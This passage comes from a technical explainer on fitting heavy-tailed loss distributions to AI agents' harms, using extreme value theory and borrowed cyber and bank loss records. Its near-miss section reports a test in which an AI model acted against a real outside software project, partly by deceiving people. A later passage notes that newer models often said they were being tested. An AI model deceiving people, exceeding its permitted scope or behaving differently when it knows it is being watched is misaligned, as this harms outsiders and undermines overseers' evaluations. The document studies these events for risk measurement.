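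These ratings are not evidence of a light tail, because they come from a field on national security impact, which Abraham and colleagues think reflects regulatory or social consequences more than physical injury. The database includes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018, and neither has a severe rating.

The counts are unreliable too. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which provides a rare independent check. From 2019 to early 2025, the news-based database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The state also publishes the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. For most other AI systems, nobody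 publishes the number of tasks completed, so a rise in incidents may reflect only a rise in use.

### A near miss as a worked case

Some of the most informative events cause no loss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model acted against an unrelated, real software project, partly by deceiving people. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. A record of the event might look like this.

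| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One test run |
| System | Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without cyber safeguards |
| Failure | Yes, against a real project outside the test |
| Parties at risk | The project's maintainer and users |
| Baseline | The same period without the test |
| Actual loss | None, according to the institute |
| Possible loss | A separate scenario with its assumptions stated |
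| Exposure | The number of comparable runs |

The entry keeps failure and harm apart, as Srivastava recommends. The framework writes the expected loss from a given kind of failure as

E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm].

For example, suppose one order in 100 brings counterfeit pads, a mechanic catches nine in ten of them, and each one that gets through does $2,000 of harm on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $2 an order. The pads the mechanic catches are near misses. They add nothing to the recorded loss, but they show how much loss the inspection prevents. Without it, the expected loss would be $20 an order.

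The Mythos test belongs in the record with a loss of zero, because leaving it out would discard evidence about how often the model fails. Entering an imagined loss of, say, $10 million among real losses would be worse, because estimates of ξ depend mainly on the largest values, and one guess could determine the result. The imagined loss belongs in a stress scenario. The recorded loss would be small but positive, rather than zero, if the maintainer spent time dealing with the model's actions and the definition of loss includes outsiders' time.

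The event also happened outside ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Such runs are evidence about the model in that configuration, but they do not give the failure rate of a purchasing agent with safeguards on. Runs that end without harm also cannot show how large a loss would be, however many there are.

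### Borrowed records

Xu and colleagues found no closed insurance claims for AI agents, so they calculated losses by applying fixed rules to logs of agents' actions. They used 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. An expert check left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the size of the losses they produce. A tail fitted to these losses would largely reproduce the severities the researchers assumed, so observed losses have to come from other fields.

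Cyber incidents are an obvious source of loss records. Of the 111,253 incidents that Eling and colleagues assembled from Advisen, only 5,789 since 2001 have a known financial loss. A second database, SAS OpRisk, contributed 2,123 cyber events. In most cases the losses had an infinite mean. Eling and colleagues' 2025 journal article, *The changing landscape of cyber risk*, reports a tail index α below 1, and therefore ξ above 1, for every type of cyber data examined.

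Trends in these losses are much less certain than their heavy tail. In an August draft, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022) found that losses had shifted toward smaller amounts. The 2023 draft found no significant change in severity, and a later version found that malicious incidents had become more costly since 2018. A company relying on the trend would therefore have reached a different conclusion from each version, although all three used three large databases of cyber incidents and found heavy tails.

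Banks have kept records of operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A 2004 study by Marco Moscadelli, which Cirillo and Taleb summarize, covers about 47,000 losses at 89 banks. The estimate of ξ was above 1 in six of eight business lines and highest in commercial banking, at 1.39. It was significantly above 1 in three lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. In asset management it was 0.85, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance.

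Each tail estimate uses only a fraction of the 47,000 losses. The asset management estimate, for instance, comes from 1,109 losses, of which only 107 exceeded the threshold for the fit. Combining the business lines doesn't help, since the line with the heaviest tail tends to dominate the total loss. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) warn about the consequences of infinite-mean models for risk management, since a single loss can ruin a bank when the mean is infinite.

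Hurricane losses have lighter tails than these. In *An imperfect storm* (2018), Conte and Kelly rejected thin-tailed distributions for the damage from US tropical cyclones. Their estimates imply a finite mean and an infinite variance, so ξ lies between 0.5 and 1. Across the three fields, plausible values of ξ run from about 0.5 to well above 1, so whether the average loss is finite depends on which field the company takes its value from.

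### What the records leave out

Loss records often omit small losses. SAS OpRisk, for example, includes only losses above $100,000. This has little effect on an estimate of ξ, because once a generalized Pareto distribution fits above some threshold, raising the threshold changes only its scale β. But the average recorded loss is far above the average of all losses, so it cannot serve as k, the limit on average hidden cost that the quantilizer's guarantee needs. Estimating the chance that an action causes a loss above $100,000 also requires a count of the actions that caused smaller losses or none. For the van company, an audit of a few hundred ordinary orders would reveal more about typical harm than any database of large losses, but very little about ξ.

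Thresholds can also reverse which type of incident appears more costly. Malicious incidents cost more than negligent ones in Advisen but less in SAS OpRisk. Eling and colleagues suggest this is because Advisen contains more accidental data disclosures, which tend to be cheap.

Missing records of large losses do more harm, because they change the apparent shape of the tail. Suppose losses follow a power law with index α, and the chance that a loss of size x becomes public falls as x^(−d), perhaps because firms settle the worst cases in secret. The published losses then follow a power law with index α + d. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the true ξ is 1 and the mean is infinite, but the published losses have a ξ of 0.67 and a finite mean. Collecting more published losses would narrow the uncertainty around 0.67 without correcting the bias.

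News coverage can have the opposite effect. If larger losses are more likely to be reported, the published tail looks heavier than the true one, at least up to the size at which every loss is reported. Eling and colleagues tested for selective reporting using the introduction of US laws that require firms to disclose data breaches, and found no strong sign of serious bias. This is reassuring about data breaches, but no comparable law requires a company to disclose that its purchasing agent bought bad brake pads.

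Reporting delays make recent loss records incomplete. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in news reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. In the cyber data, incident counts corrected for reporting delays rose much faster than the raw counts. A new AI system may therefore look safe in its first months partly because its worst failures have not yet become known.

### Lookalike distributions

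*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using the loss distribution of a comparable process, called a lookalike distribution, until enough AI data exist. One version starts with a known distribution, such as the time existing warehouse robots take to pick goods, and adds a small probability ε of a draw from a heavy tail. Experts choose ε and the ξ of the added tail. The other version assumes that the AI system behaves like the process it replaces, then refits the distribution as data arrive and switches to a heavier-tailed one if the fit is poor.

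Perrier tests the first version on an invented delivery business with three stages. In one simulation, using AI at every stage cuts the chance of a total above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of totals from about 50 to 63. This illustrates how a system can improve ordinary results while worsening rare ones. It isn't evidence that AI systems do this, because Perrier assumed the added failures and gave them a probability of about 2% at each stage.

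In the second version, the starting distribution limits how much the data can change the estimated tail. Perrier's example is the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for machine lifetimes. Its ξ is zero whatever its parameters, so refitting it can never produce a power law. Only switching to another distribution can, and that requires signs of trouble in the early data. If one order in 1,000 draws from a heavy tail, a record of 1,000 orders has a 37% chance of containing no such draw.

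A lookalike is more credible if its losses become large for the same reasons the AI system's would. An agent that can make payments resembles a bank employee with the authority to trade, because the damage in both cases depends on the extent of that authority and how long errors go unnoticed. Hurricanes resemble a faulty software update because both can cause losses in many places at once. But an agent that pushes its score as high as it can may find weak points as a human attacker does, whereas a storm does not search for them. Malicious cyber incidents may therefore be a closer match for a strong optimizer, and negligent ones for an imitator. This choice affects the tail estimate, because Eling and colleagues found in 2023 that the tail of malicious incidents was growing heavier while that of negligent ones was stable or growing lighter.

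The definitions must match as well. A ξ for losses to banks does not apply to harm to the public, and a ξ per incident does not apply to orders unless the company also knows how many orders lead to an incident. The company can check a lookalike against its own moderate losses and has reason to drop it if the match is poor, but a good match does not confirm that the tails also match.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the company knows from its own records that one order in 1,000 does more than $10,000 of harm, and it uses outside records only for the shape of the tail above that level. For a simple Pareto tail with shape parameter ξ, the chance that an order does more than $1 million of harm is 0.001 × 100^(−1/ξ).

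| Borrowed ξ | Where the value comes from | Chance of more than $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lower end of the range for hurricanes | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.85 | Asset management at banks | 1 in 225,000 |
| 1.39 | Commercial banking | 1 in 27,500 |

The highest probability is about 360 times the lowest. Unless the company can rule out some of these lookalikes, it can't defend a single figure for the tail, and under Srivastava's rule it would report a stress scenario instead. The company can still use the calculation to check whether a decision would change between the top row and the bottom row.

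### Models that change faster than their records

Even a perfect loss record describes only the system that produced it. If one order in 1,000 causes a loss large enough to use in fitting the tail, a company that places 1,000 orders a month will need nearly nine years to collect 107 such losses, the number used for the asset management estimate. It will probably replace its AI model many times in those years. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from its July test, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real use.

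Srivastava deals with this by linking each piece of evidence to the configuration that produced it and stating how strongly the evidence depends on each component. By default, after a major change to the model, evidence that depends critically on the model becomes invalid, evidence that depends on it less strongly needs a new test, and evidence that depends on it only slightly needs a review.

This suggests keeping the parts of the loss separate. How often the agent buys counterfeit pads depends heavily on the model, so the company has to measure it again after each major update. The cost of a brake failure depends mostly on vans, roads and medical bills, so old records remain useful for estimating it. The combined tail can still change if a new model fails in different ways. For example, a new model might buy fewer counterfeit pads but share the company's bank details with a fraudulent seller,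 and records of brake failures don't help estimate that loss.

Pooling records across customers is faster than waiting, but it works only if the agents do similar jobs. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent's losses from its logs only when the agent has a defined role, with fixed kinds of task and limited permissions. They derive how many comparable episodes are enough to make log-based prices reliably more accurate than one price for everybody. That number grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so doubling the largest loss multiplies it by 16 if nothing else changes. An agent that buys only van parts can build up comparable episodes, but one that may take on any task has no such history, and its past losses may have little in common with its next one.

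## Fitting a tail to loss data

A record of losses ends at the largest loss so far, but the company also has to plan for bigger ones. To estimate their probability, it has to assume a shape for the tail beyond the record. Extreme value theory narrows the possible shapes to a small family of curves, and the company can use its largest losses to choose among them.

### Why large values share a few shapes

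If an average of t out of n independent costs from the same distribution exceed some level, the probability that the largest cost does not exceed it is (1 − t/n)^n, which approaches e^(−t) as n grows. The distribution of the largest cost therefore depends on how t falls as the level rises. For an exponential cost with a mean of 1, t = e^(−x) at the level ln n + x. For a Pareto cost with a minimum of 1 and ξ = 1, t = 1/x at the level nx. For a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1, t = x at the level 1 − x/n.

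These examples represent the only three kinds of limit. The largest cost in two years is the larger of two yearly maxima, so a limiting distribution must keep its form, apart from a shift and a change of scale, when we take the larger of two draws from it. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, only three families can be limits: the Gumbel (ξ = 0), the Fréchet (ξ above 0, for power laws) and a reversed Weibull (ξ below 0, for bounded tails). Like the central limit theorem for averages, this theorem applies even if we don't know the original distribution, but it requires the maximum to settle into some limit, which doesn't happen if the tail falls as slowly as 1/ln x.

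Yearly maxima waste information, since a year with two disasters contributes only one loss. Many analysts instead keep every loss above a high threshold, an approach that Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, trace to the early 1970s. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers these losses. It applies to the same distributions as the first theorem, with the same ξ, and gives the generalized Pareto distribution from the first section. With the threshold written out, the formula is:

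P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here X is a loss, u is the threshold and x is an amount above the threshold. As before, ξ is the shape parameter and β is the scale, a positive number in the same unit as the loss.

With a threshold of $10,000, β = $8,000 and ξ = 0.5, a loss that exceeds the threshold has a 1 in 36 chance of exceeding $90,000, because (1 + 0.5 × 80/8)^(−2) = 1/36. If 5% of recorded losses exceed the threshold, about one recorded loss in 720 exceeds $90,000.

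Raising the threshold from u to v leaves ξ unchanged and changes β to β + ξ(v − u). At a threshold of $20,000, the same tail has ξ = 0.5 and β = $13,000. Most checks of a fitted tail rely on ξ staying the same as the threshold rises.

### Fitting and checking

The company picks a threshold, subtracts it from each larger loss to get the excesses, and finds the values of ξ and β that make those excesses most probable. This method, maximum likelihood, allows ξ to be positive, zero or negative. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least about 20 excesses and warn that the estimates can have a large bias in small samples.

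A mean-excess plot is one way to check the fit. For each candidate threshold v, it shows the average amount by which losses above v exceed v. Under a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, this average is (β + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), so the plot should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is level for an exponential tail, falls for a bounded one, and rises one dollar for each dollar added to the threshold when ξ = 0.5. The right-hand end of the plot is usually erratic because it depends on only a few losses.

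When ξ is 1 or more, the true average excess is infinite and the plot no longer works, as Chen and Wang point out. The median excess is still finite, and it rises linearly with the threshold, with slope 2^ξ − 1. *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006), a study of operational losses at seven US financial institutions, considered median plots for this reason. It found that such plots could justify a variety of thresholds, some giving low estimates of risk and some high.

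A quantile plot checks the fit more directly. The company sorts its excesses and plots each one against the value the fitted curve predicts for that rank. If the curve fits well, the points should lie near the diagonal. To see how much scatter is normal, the company can simulate many data sets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one and draw a band around the results. The band is often so wide at the top that almost any largest loss would fall inside it.

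### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold includes ordinary losses, which may follow a different curve and so bias the estimate of ξ, while a high one leaves too few excesses to estimate ξ precisely. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most data, ordinary losses merge gradually into the tail, so there is no correct threshold.

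A common rule is to keep the top 1% to 5% of the data. In theory, this fraction should shrink as the dataset grows. Belzile and Davison simulated data from many distributions to find the threshold that gave the best estimate of the level exceeded once in 1,000 observations. The best threshold usually kept the top 10% to 13% of the data, so a very high threshold can lose more precision than it gains in accuracy.

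They also compared the procedures on 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen procedures fit a generalized Pareto distribution or an extension of it. These kept between 34 and 663 excesses and gave a ξ between 0.07 and 0.24, but their estimates of the rainfall level expected once in 100 years all lay between 108 and 125 millimetres. Another 21 procedures, nearly all using the Hill estimator, gave a ξ between 0.20 and 0.51 and a 100-year level between 48 and 348 millimetres.

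The agreement among the first 14 procedures is encouraging, but a 100-year level lies within the 139-summer record. Whether an average cost is finite depends on losses far beyond any record, where a small difference in ξ matters a great deal.

The company should therefore refit the curve at several thresholds and report all the results. If ξ stays roughly constant, the choice of threshold matters little. But the estimates share most of their data, so they will look somewhat stable in any case. Each estimate also needs an interval, and the usual interval leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. For the probability or size of very large losses, the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it, because the possible errors are lopsided.

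### Ten losses by hand

The Hill estimator is simple enough to calculate by hand. It assumes that losses above the threshold follow a power law that starts at the threshold. The natural logarithm of the ratio of each such loss to the threshold then follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so the average of these logarithms estimates ξ.

Suppose the company has recorded 200 losses and the largest ten, in thousands of dollars, are 40/i for i from 1 to 10: 40, 20, 13.3, 10, 8, 6.7, 5.7, 5, 4.4 and 4. The threshold is the eleventh largest loss, 40/11 or about 3.6. Dividing each of the ten losses by the threshold gives 11/i, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.40, 1.70, 1.30, 1.01, 0.79, 0.61, 0.45, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.10. They add up to 8.87, and the estimate of ξ is their mean, about 0.89.

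The standard error of the Hill estimator is about ξ/√n for n excesses, which here is 0.89/√10 = 0.28. A 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from roughly 0.34 to 1.44. The mean is finite at the lower end and infinite at the upper end, so we cannot tell from these losses whether the mean is finite. The losses are exactly ten evenly spaced quantiles of a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.

The estimate depends strongly on the largest loss. Without it, the other nine losses give an estimate of about 0.72. If it had been $400,000 instead of $40,000, the estimate would have been 1.12. Removing the worst loss as an outlier, or a crash injuring two people instead of one, can therefore change the estimate by as much as the difference between two industries.

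The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the data. The company estimates the loss that only one in 10,000 recorded losses would exceed by multiplying the threshold by (0.05/0.0001)^ξ = 500^ξ. The result is about $900,000 with the central estimate of ξ, but $30,000 and $28 million with the two ends of its interval. The low figure is implausible, because one of the 200 losses recorded so far was already $40,000. This suggests that a symmetric interval for ξ is a crude approximation with only ten losses above the threshold.

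Adding a constant to every loss also changes the Hill estimate, even though it does not change how slowly the tail falls. If every recorded loss included a fixed $10,000 for an investigation, the estimate would drop from 0.89 to 0.38. A generalized Pareto fit avoids this problem because it uses only the excesses over the threshold, but it is less precise. If it had also given an estimate of 0.89, its interval would have run from about −0.3 to 2.1, which includes both bounded tails and tails with infinite means.

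### How many losses are enough

For a generalized Pareto fit, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. To distinguish ξ = 0.5 from zero, the 95% interval around 0.5 must exclude zero. This means 1.96 × 1.5/√n must be less than 0.5, which requires about 35 excesses. Estimating a ξ near 1 to within 0.1 requires 1.96 × 2/√n to be at most 0.1, which takes about 1,500 excesses.

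| Aim | Excesses needed | Recorded losses, if 5% exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish ξ = 0.5 from 0 | 35 | 700 |
| Distinguish ξ = 0.8 from 1 | 310 | 6,200 |
| Fix ξ near 1 to within 0.1 | 1,500 | 30,000 |

These figures are minimums. When the true ξ is 0.5, about half of samples give an estimate below 0.5, so 35 excesses give only an even chance of excluding zero. Raising that chance to nine in ten takes about 80 excesses.

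By this formula, the asset management estimate in the previous section, 0.85 from 107 excesses, has an interval of about 0.5 to 1.2. The van company, at its assumed rate of one usable loss a month, would need 125 years to collect 1,500. Pooling the records of a hundred comparable companies would cut this to 15 months if their losses are independent.

The Hill estimator needs only about 400 excesses to estimate a ξ near 1 to within 0.1. It needs so few because it assumes a power law, which means it cannot show whether ξ is zero or negative.

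The formula covers only random error, not bias. Dutta and Perry cite simulations in which heavier tails needed higher thresholds and larger samples, often more than 2,000 observations, to reduce the bias to a tolerable level. They think it is reasonable to expect samples of fewer than 100,000 operational losses to produce inflated estimates of risk.

### Misleading fits

The best-known source of bias is the lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and a true ξ of zero. If the logarithm of the losses has a standard deviation of 2.5, the tail falls as if ξ were 1.01 at the level that 5% of losses exceed. This local value drops to 0.66 at the level that one loss in 1,000 exceeds, and is still 0.47 at one in a million. A fit to real data approximates the local value, not the eventual value of zero. The same slow convergence gives normally distributed data a negative fitted ξ, which wrongly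 implies an upper limit.

When a lognormal tail is mistaken for a power law, the estimate of ξ falls as the threshold rises, but this is hard to detect in practice. Even with 100,000 losses, only 100 exceed the one-in-1,000 level, so the fall from 1.01 to 0.66 is about two standard errors.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes another check, which compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting power law and under the best-fitting lognormal. The test often doesn't clearly favor either distribution, and *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) reports that the lognormal is hard to reject over a wide range of sample sizes.

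A mixture of two kinds of loss causes a different error. Suppose 999 losses in 1,000 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, and the remaining one comes from a power law that starts at $20,000. A record of 200 losses will probably contain no severe ones, and the fitted ξ will then be near zero. A record of 10,000 would include about ten, which would appear on the quantile plot as a group of points far above the line, but ten are too few to estimate ξ for the severe losses. Recording the cause of each loss helps, because the company can then estimate how often severe losses occur and use other sources to estimate their ξ.

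Pooling customers whose losses have light tails can also produce a power law. Suppose each customer's losses are exponentially distributed, but some customers have much larger average losses than others. If the reciprocals of those averages also follow an exponential distribution, the pooled losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1. The pooled fit is then correct for an agent assigned to a random customer but wrong for every individual customer. A drop in ξ when the company fits similar customers separately is a sign of this mixing.

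Dependent losses make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a faulty update causes large losses in groups of five similar ones, 1,500 excesses carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than twice the calculated one. The extremal index measures this clustering and equals one divided by the average cluster size, here 0.2. Excesses in a cluster occur close together in time or share a cause. The company can keep only the largest loss in each cluster, but the estimate then describes clusters rather than individual orders. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, dependence over time had little effect on the choice of threshold, but ignoring it strongly biased the estimated size of rare events.

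Finally, a fit assumes that all the losses come from the same distribution, but AI systems change. The company can check for this by fitting the older and newer halves of the record separately. With 100 excesses in total and a ξ near 1, the difference between the two estimates of ξ has a standard error of 0.4, so ξ would have to change by about 0.8 for the company to notice. A new model could therefore make a finite mean infinite without the company detecting the change in the loss record.

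More complex models let the tail vary. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) let the tail parameter for cyber losses depend on time and on characteristics of the affected company. Only 3,792 of more than 132,000 recorded events had the loss and company data this required. The threshold may need to vary too. According to *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025), a constant threshold may bias estimates of road safety when traffic volume or the road's design speed changes. Each added parameter requires more data, which a company with a few dozen losses above the threshold does not have.

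### Whether to believe an infinite mean

Fits to loss data often give a ξ above 1, and statisticians disagree about how to interpret them. For cyber losses, Eling and colleagues found infinite means in most of their data. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which uses a different database, reports a tail index α of 1.24, with a margin of 0.025. This corresponds to a ξ of about 0.81 and a finite mean. The margin covers only sampling error within one database, not the difference between databases.

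An infinite mean rules out any limit k on average hidden cost, and it can also make sharing risk increase the chance of a very large loss. If n companies with independent power-law losses each agree to pay 1/n of the total, the chance that a company's payment exceeds a very high level is multiplied by about n^(1 − 1/ξ). With five companies, the chance falls to a fifth if ξ = 0.5 but more than doubles if ξ = 2. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, gives conditions under which pooling infinite-mean losses raises the chance of exceeding every level, not only very high ones.

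The dispute is sharpest over banks' operational losses, the subject of the warning by Neslehová and colleagues. Dutta and Perry tested several kinds of model on their seven institutions, each with at least 1,000 losses. For more than half of the institutions, the generalized Pareto fit gave an infinite mean at every threshold. Dutta and Perry also used each model to estimate the yearly loss that an institution would exceed once in 1,000 years. With the top 5% of losses in the tail, the generalized Pareto estimate exceeded total assets at three institutions. Statistical tests did not reveal these problems, because the distribution passed them at almost every threshold.

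Dutta and Perry preferred a more flexible distribution, the g-and-h. It is the distribution of ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) · e^(hZ²/2), where Z is a normal variable. The parameter g controls the lopsidedness, and h is the value that ξ approaches far out in the tail. The g-and-h fitted the data at least as well, and its median estimate was 0.79% of assets.

An estimated loss larger than the bank's total assets is good evidence that the curve is wrong somewhere beyond the data, at least for losses to the bank itself, but it does not show where the true tail departs from the curve. Dutta and Perry counted an estimate as reasonable if it was below 3% of assets, about eight times the median figure that institutions had reported. This kind of test favours models that agree with what banks already believe about their risks, and those beliefs might be too optimistic. Most of the records also covered only two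 or three years. In a related study, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan had only one year of data from each bank and called their results preliminary.

Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) give a stronger reason for doubt in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*. They drew a million values from a g-and-h distribution with g = 4 and h = 0.2, so the true ξ was 0.2 and the mean was finite. When they plotted the Hill estimate over a range of thresholds, it stayed fairly flat at about 1.2, which indicates an infinite mean. A flat plot is the usual sign of a reliable estimate. With g = 2, which is closer to what Dutta and Perry found at banks, the Hill estimate from samples of 2,000 was typically off by nearly four times the true ξ. Maximum likelihood did about as badly.

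This experiment shows that a stable estimate above 1 does not prove the mean is infinite, even with far more data than the van company will ever have. Real losses may not follow a g-and-h distribution, however. The same slow convergence also makes an h of 0.2 just as hard to confirm from the tail, so the finite mean in Dutta and Perry's model comes partly from the choice of formula.

In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) start from the objection in the first section that losses have a ceiling. They add that an analyst who knows the ceiling can account for it when fitting the tail.

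Chen and Wang, who defend infinite-mean models, note that an infinite mean can arise from ordinary quantities. For example, if U is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. The harm from a hidden fault might also have an infinite mean if it is inversely proportional to how closely anyone is watching. Chen and Wang also repeat the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's point that a finite average in every sample is no evidence that the true mean is finite. For a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1, the sample average grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so making a record 1,000 times as long typically raises its average by about seven times the minimum loss.

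The two sides disagree mainly about losses beyond the recorded range. A fitted ξ of 1.2 is reasonable evidence that a few large losses dominate the total up to about the largest recorded loss, but it is weak evidence about losses a thousand times larger, which the mean depends on. The company therefore shouldn't report an infinite average hidden cost or use the average of its recorded losses as k.

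When the mean loss may be infinite, Chen and Wang recommend methods that use the ranks of the losses instead of their averages. The company could report the median loss, the probability that a loss exceeds $100,000, with its interval, and the average loss after capping each loss at a stated ceiling. All three are finite even if the mean is infinite, but the capped average depends on the ceiling the company chooses.

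## Testing whether harm has a limit and whether hidden benefits offset it

If harm has a limit, its average is finite, however heavy the tail looks below that limit. The company might infer a limit from its loss records, from the fact that nobody can lose more than they have, or from controls it has placed on the agent. A limit on hidden benefits matters too. If the company knows only the net average of harms and benefits, the guarantee for quantilizers fails without that limit.

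### Estimating a limit from losses

A generalized Pareto distribution with a negative ξ ends at a largest possible value:

endpoint = u − β/ξ,

where u is the threshold and β the scale. With u = $10,000, β = $8,000 and ξ = −0.1, no loss can exceed $90,000. Because the formula divides by ξ, a small error in ξ moves the endpoint a long way, and at ξ = 0 there is no endpoint at all. With 107 excesses, the 95% interval for this ξ runs from about −0.27 to 0.07. If β stays fixed, the endpoint could be as low as $40,000, or there could be none. Excluding zero would take at least 310 excesses.

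Research on human lifespan uses the same formula with far more data, but has not settled whether a limit exists. In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) studied everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022, about 1.4 million people. They fitted the tail above age 100, using about 22,000 Belgian and 27,000 Dutch records, and estimated ξ at −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, each with a margin of about 0.01. For widowed women of Belgian origin in institutions, β was 2.117 years, so the estimated limit was 100 + 2.117/0.1354 = 115.6 years. For similar women who lived alone, it was 120.7 years. The median across social groups was just under 118 years in both countries.

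In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) reached a very different answer. They reanalysed 304,917 Dutch records from *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory*, by Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan, and found that ξ rose steadily with the threshold, which suggests the lower thresholds were too low. They then combined data from several countries. Using lifetimes above 105 years, they estimated a limit of about 135 years (95% interval 131 to 143). Using lifetimes above 108, they estimated 147 years (133 to more than 180), and above 110 the interval had no upper end.

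The interval from age 105 lies well above the median limit that Robben and Kleinow found, and also above 122, the age Jeanne Calment reached in the longest reliably recorded life. Both studies' narrow intervals cover only sampling error and are calculated as if the tail had settled into its final shape at the chosen threshold. When Robben and Kleinow tried thresholds from 98 to 102, ξ also drifted upward but stayed negative.

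Like normally distributed data, lifetimes with no upper limit can produce a negative ξ. In the Gompertz–Makeham model of mortality, the risk of death rises exponentially with age, but no age is impossible. A generalized Pareto fit to such lifetimes gives a negative ξ that approaches zero as the threshold rises. Akbash and Matsak (2026), in *Statistical analysis of the remaining human life expectancy*, tested this model on 154,901 women born in England and Wales in 1900 and found it consistent with their lifetimes after age 80. For Norway and Sweden, all five models they tried passed the same test, and none has an upper limit.

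Estimates of a limit also tend to be too low, which would understate the worst possible harm. Belzile and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 513 lifetimes each, with a true limit of 124.3 years, and the estimated limits were biased downward. They also report that a test on pooled data from several countries would have just over 50% power to detect a limit below 140 years. A limit of 140 years is only 14% above Calment's age, whereas the worst possible loss from an AI agent could be hundreds of times the worst recorded one.

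A negative ξ in the company's records would therefore be fair evidence that losses quickly become rare over the recorded range, but poor evidence that a loss of $100,000 cannot happen. Even if losses have no limit, extreme ones could still be very unlikely. Similarly, Belzile and colleagues estimate that even if human lifespan has no limit, a person aged 110 has roughly a one in a million chance of reaching 130.

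### Limits on what anyone can lose

Some limits are known without any loss data. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb use such a limit to correct a tail that appears to have an infinite mean. Let Y be a loss between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. They transform it into

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

and call the distribution of Z the dual distribution. Losses far below H barely change, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. For a company worth $20 million, with L = 0, a loss of $100,000 becomes $100,251 and a loss of $19 million becomes about $60 million. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z, where a power law is possible, and converts the result back with

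Y = H − (H − L) · e^((L − Z)/H).

No converted loss can exceed H, so its average is finite for any ξ.

Cirillo and Taleb applied this to the three lines of bank business in which ξ was significantly above 1, assuming a bank worth 100 billion euros. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of losses fell from infinite to about 191 million euros in corporate finance, 70 million in trading and sales, and 51 million in payment and settlement. Halving the bank's value reduced the corporate finance figure to 166 million, so a rough value for H was good enough.

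Cirillo and Taleb also tested the dual method on 1,000 simulated losses from a Pareto distribution cut off at 100 million. The true mean was 5,940. The dual method estimated 5,922, while the sample average was 3,516 and an ordinary fit implied an infinite mean. However, they had given the method the correct limit, which they could not have found from the sample.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses world population as the upper limit on deaths from an epidemic, but concedes that no model can distinguish a very distant limit from none. The shape of the tail below the limit is also open to dispute. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) checks the study's evidence for a power law against simulated lognormal data, which have a finite mean even without an upper limit.

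If harm has a limit but the limit is very high, the average harm is finite but can still be large. Suppose again that one order in 1,000 does more than $10,000 of harm, and that harm above this level follows a simple Pareto tail. The table shows how much these orders add to the average hidden cost per order if we count any harm above the limit as equal to the limit.

| Limit on harm | Added cost with ξ = 0.5 | Added cost with ξ = 1.39 |
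|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 | $280 |
| $10 billion | $20 | $1,700 |
| $100 trillion | $20 | $23,000 |

The limit makes no visible difference to the average harm when ξ = 0.5, but it determines the average when ξ = 1.39, the value for commercial banking. The first limit might be the value of the company, and the last about a year of world economic output. An average harm of $23,000 on a $200 order is finite, but it is no more useful for choosing a strategy than an infinite one.

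Bankruptcy law caps what the company pays but not the harm it causes, so the low limit in the first row applies only if the company leaves out other people's losses, as Cirillo and Taleb do for banks.

### Limits built into the agent

The company can also create a limit, for example by having its bank reject any payment by the agent above $500. This limit is much firmer than an estimated endpoint because it doesn't depend on past losses or the agent's behaviour, but it applies only to the payment.

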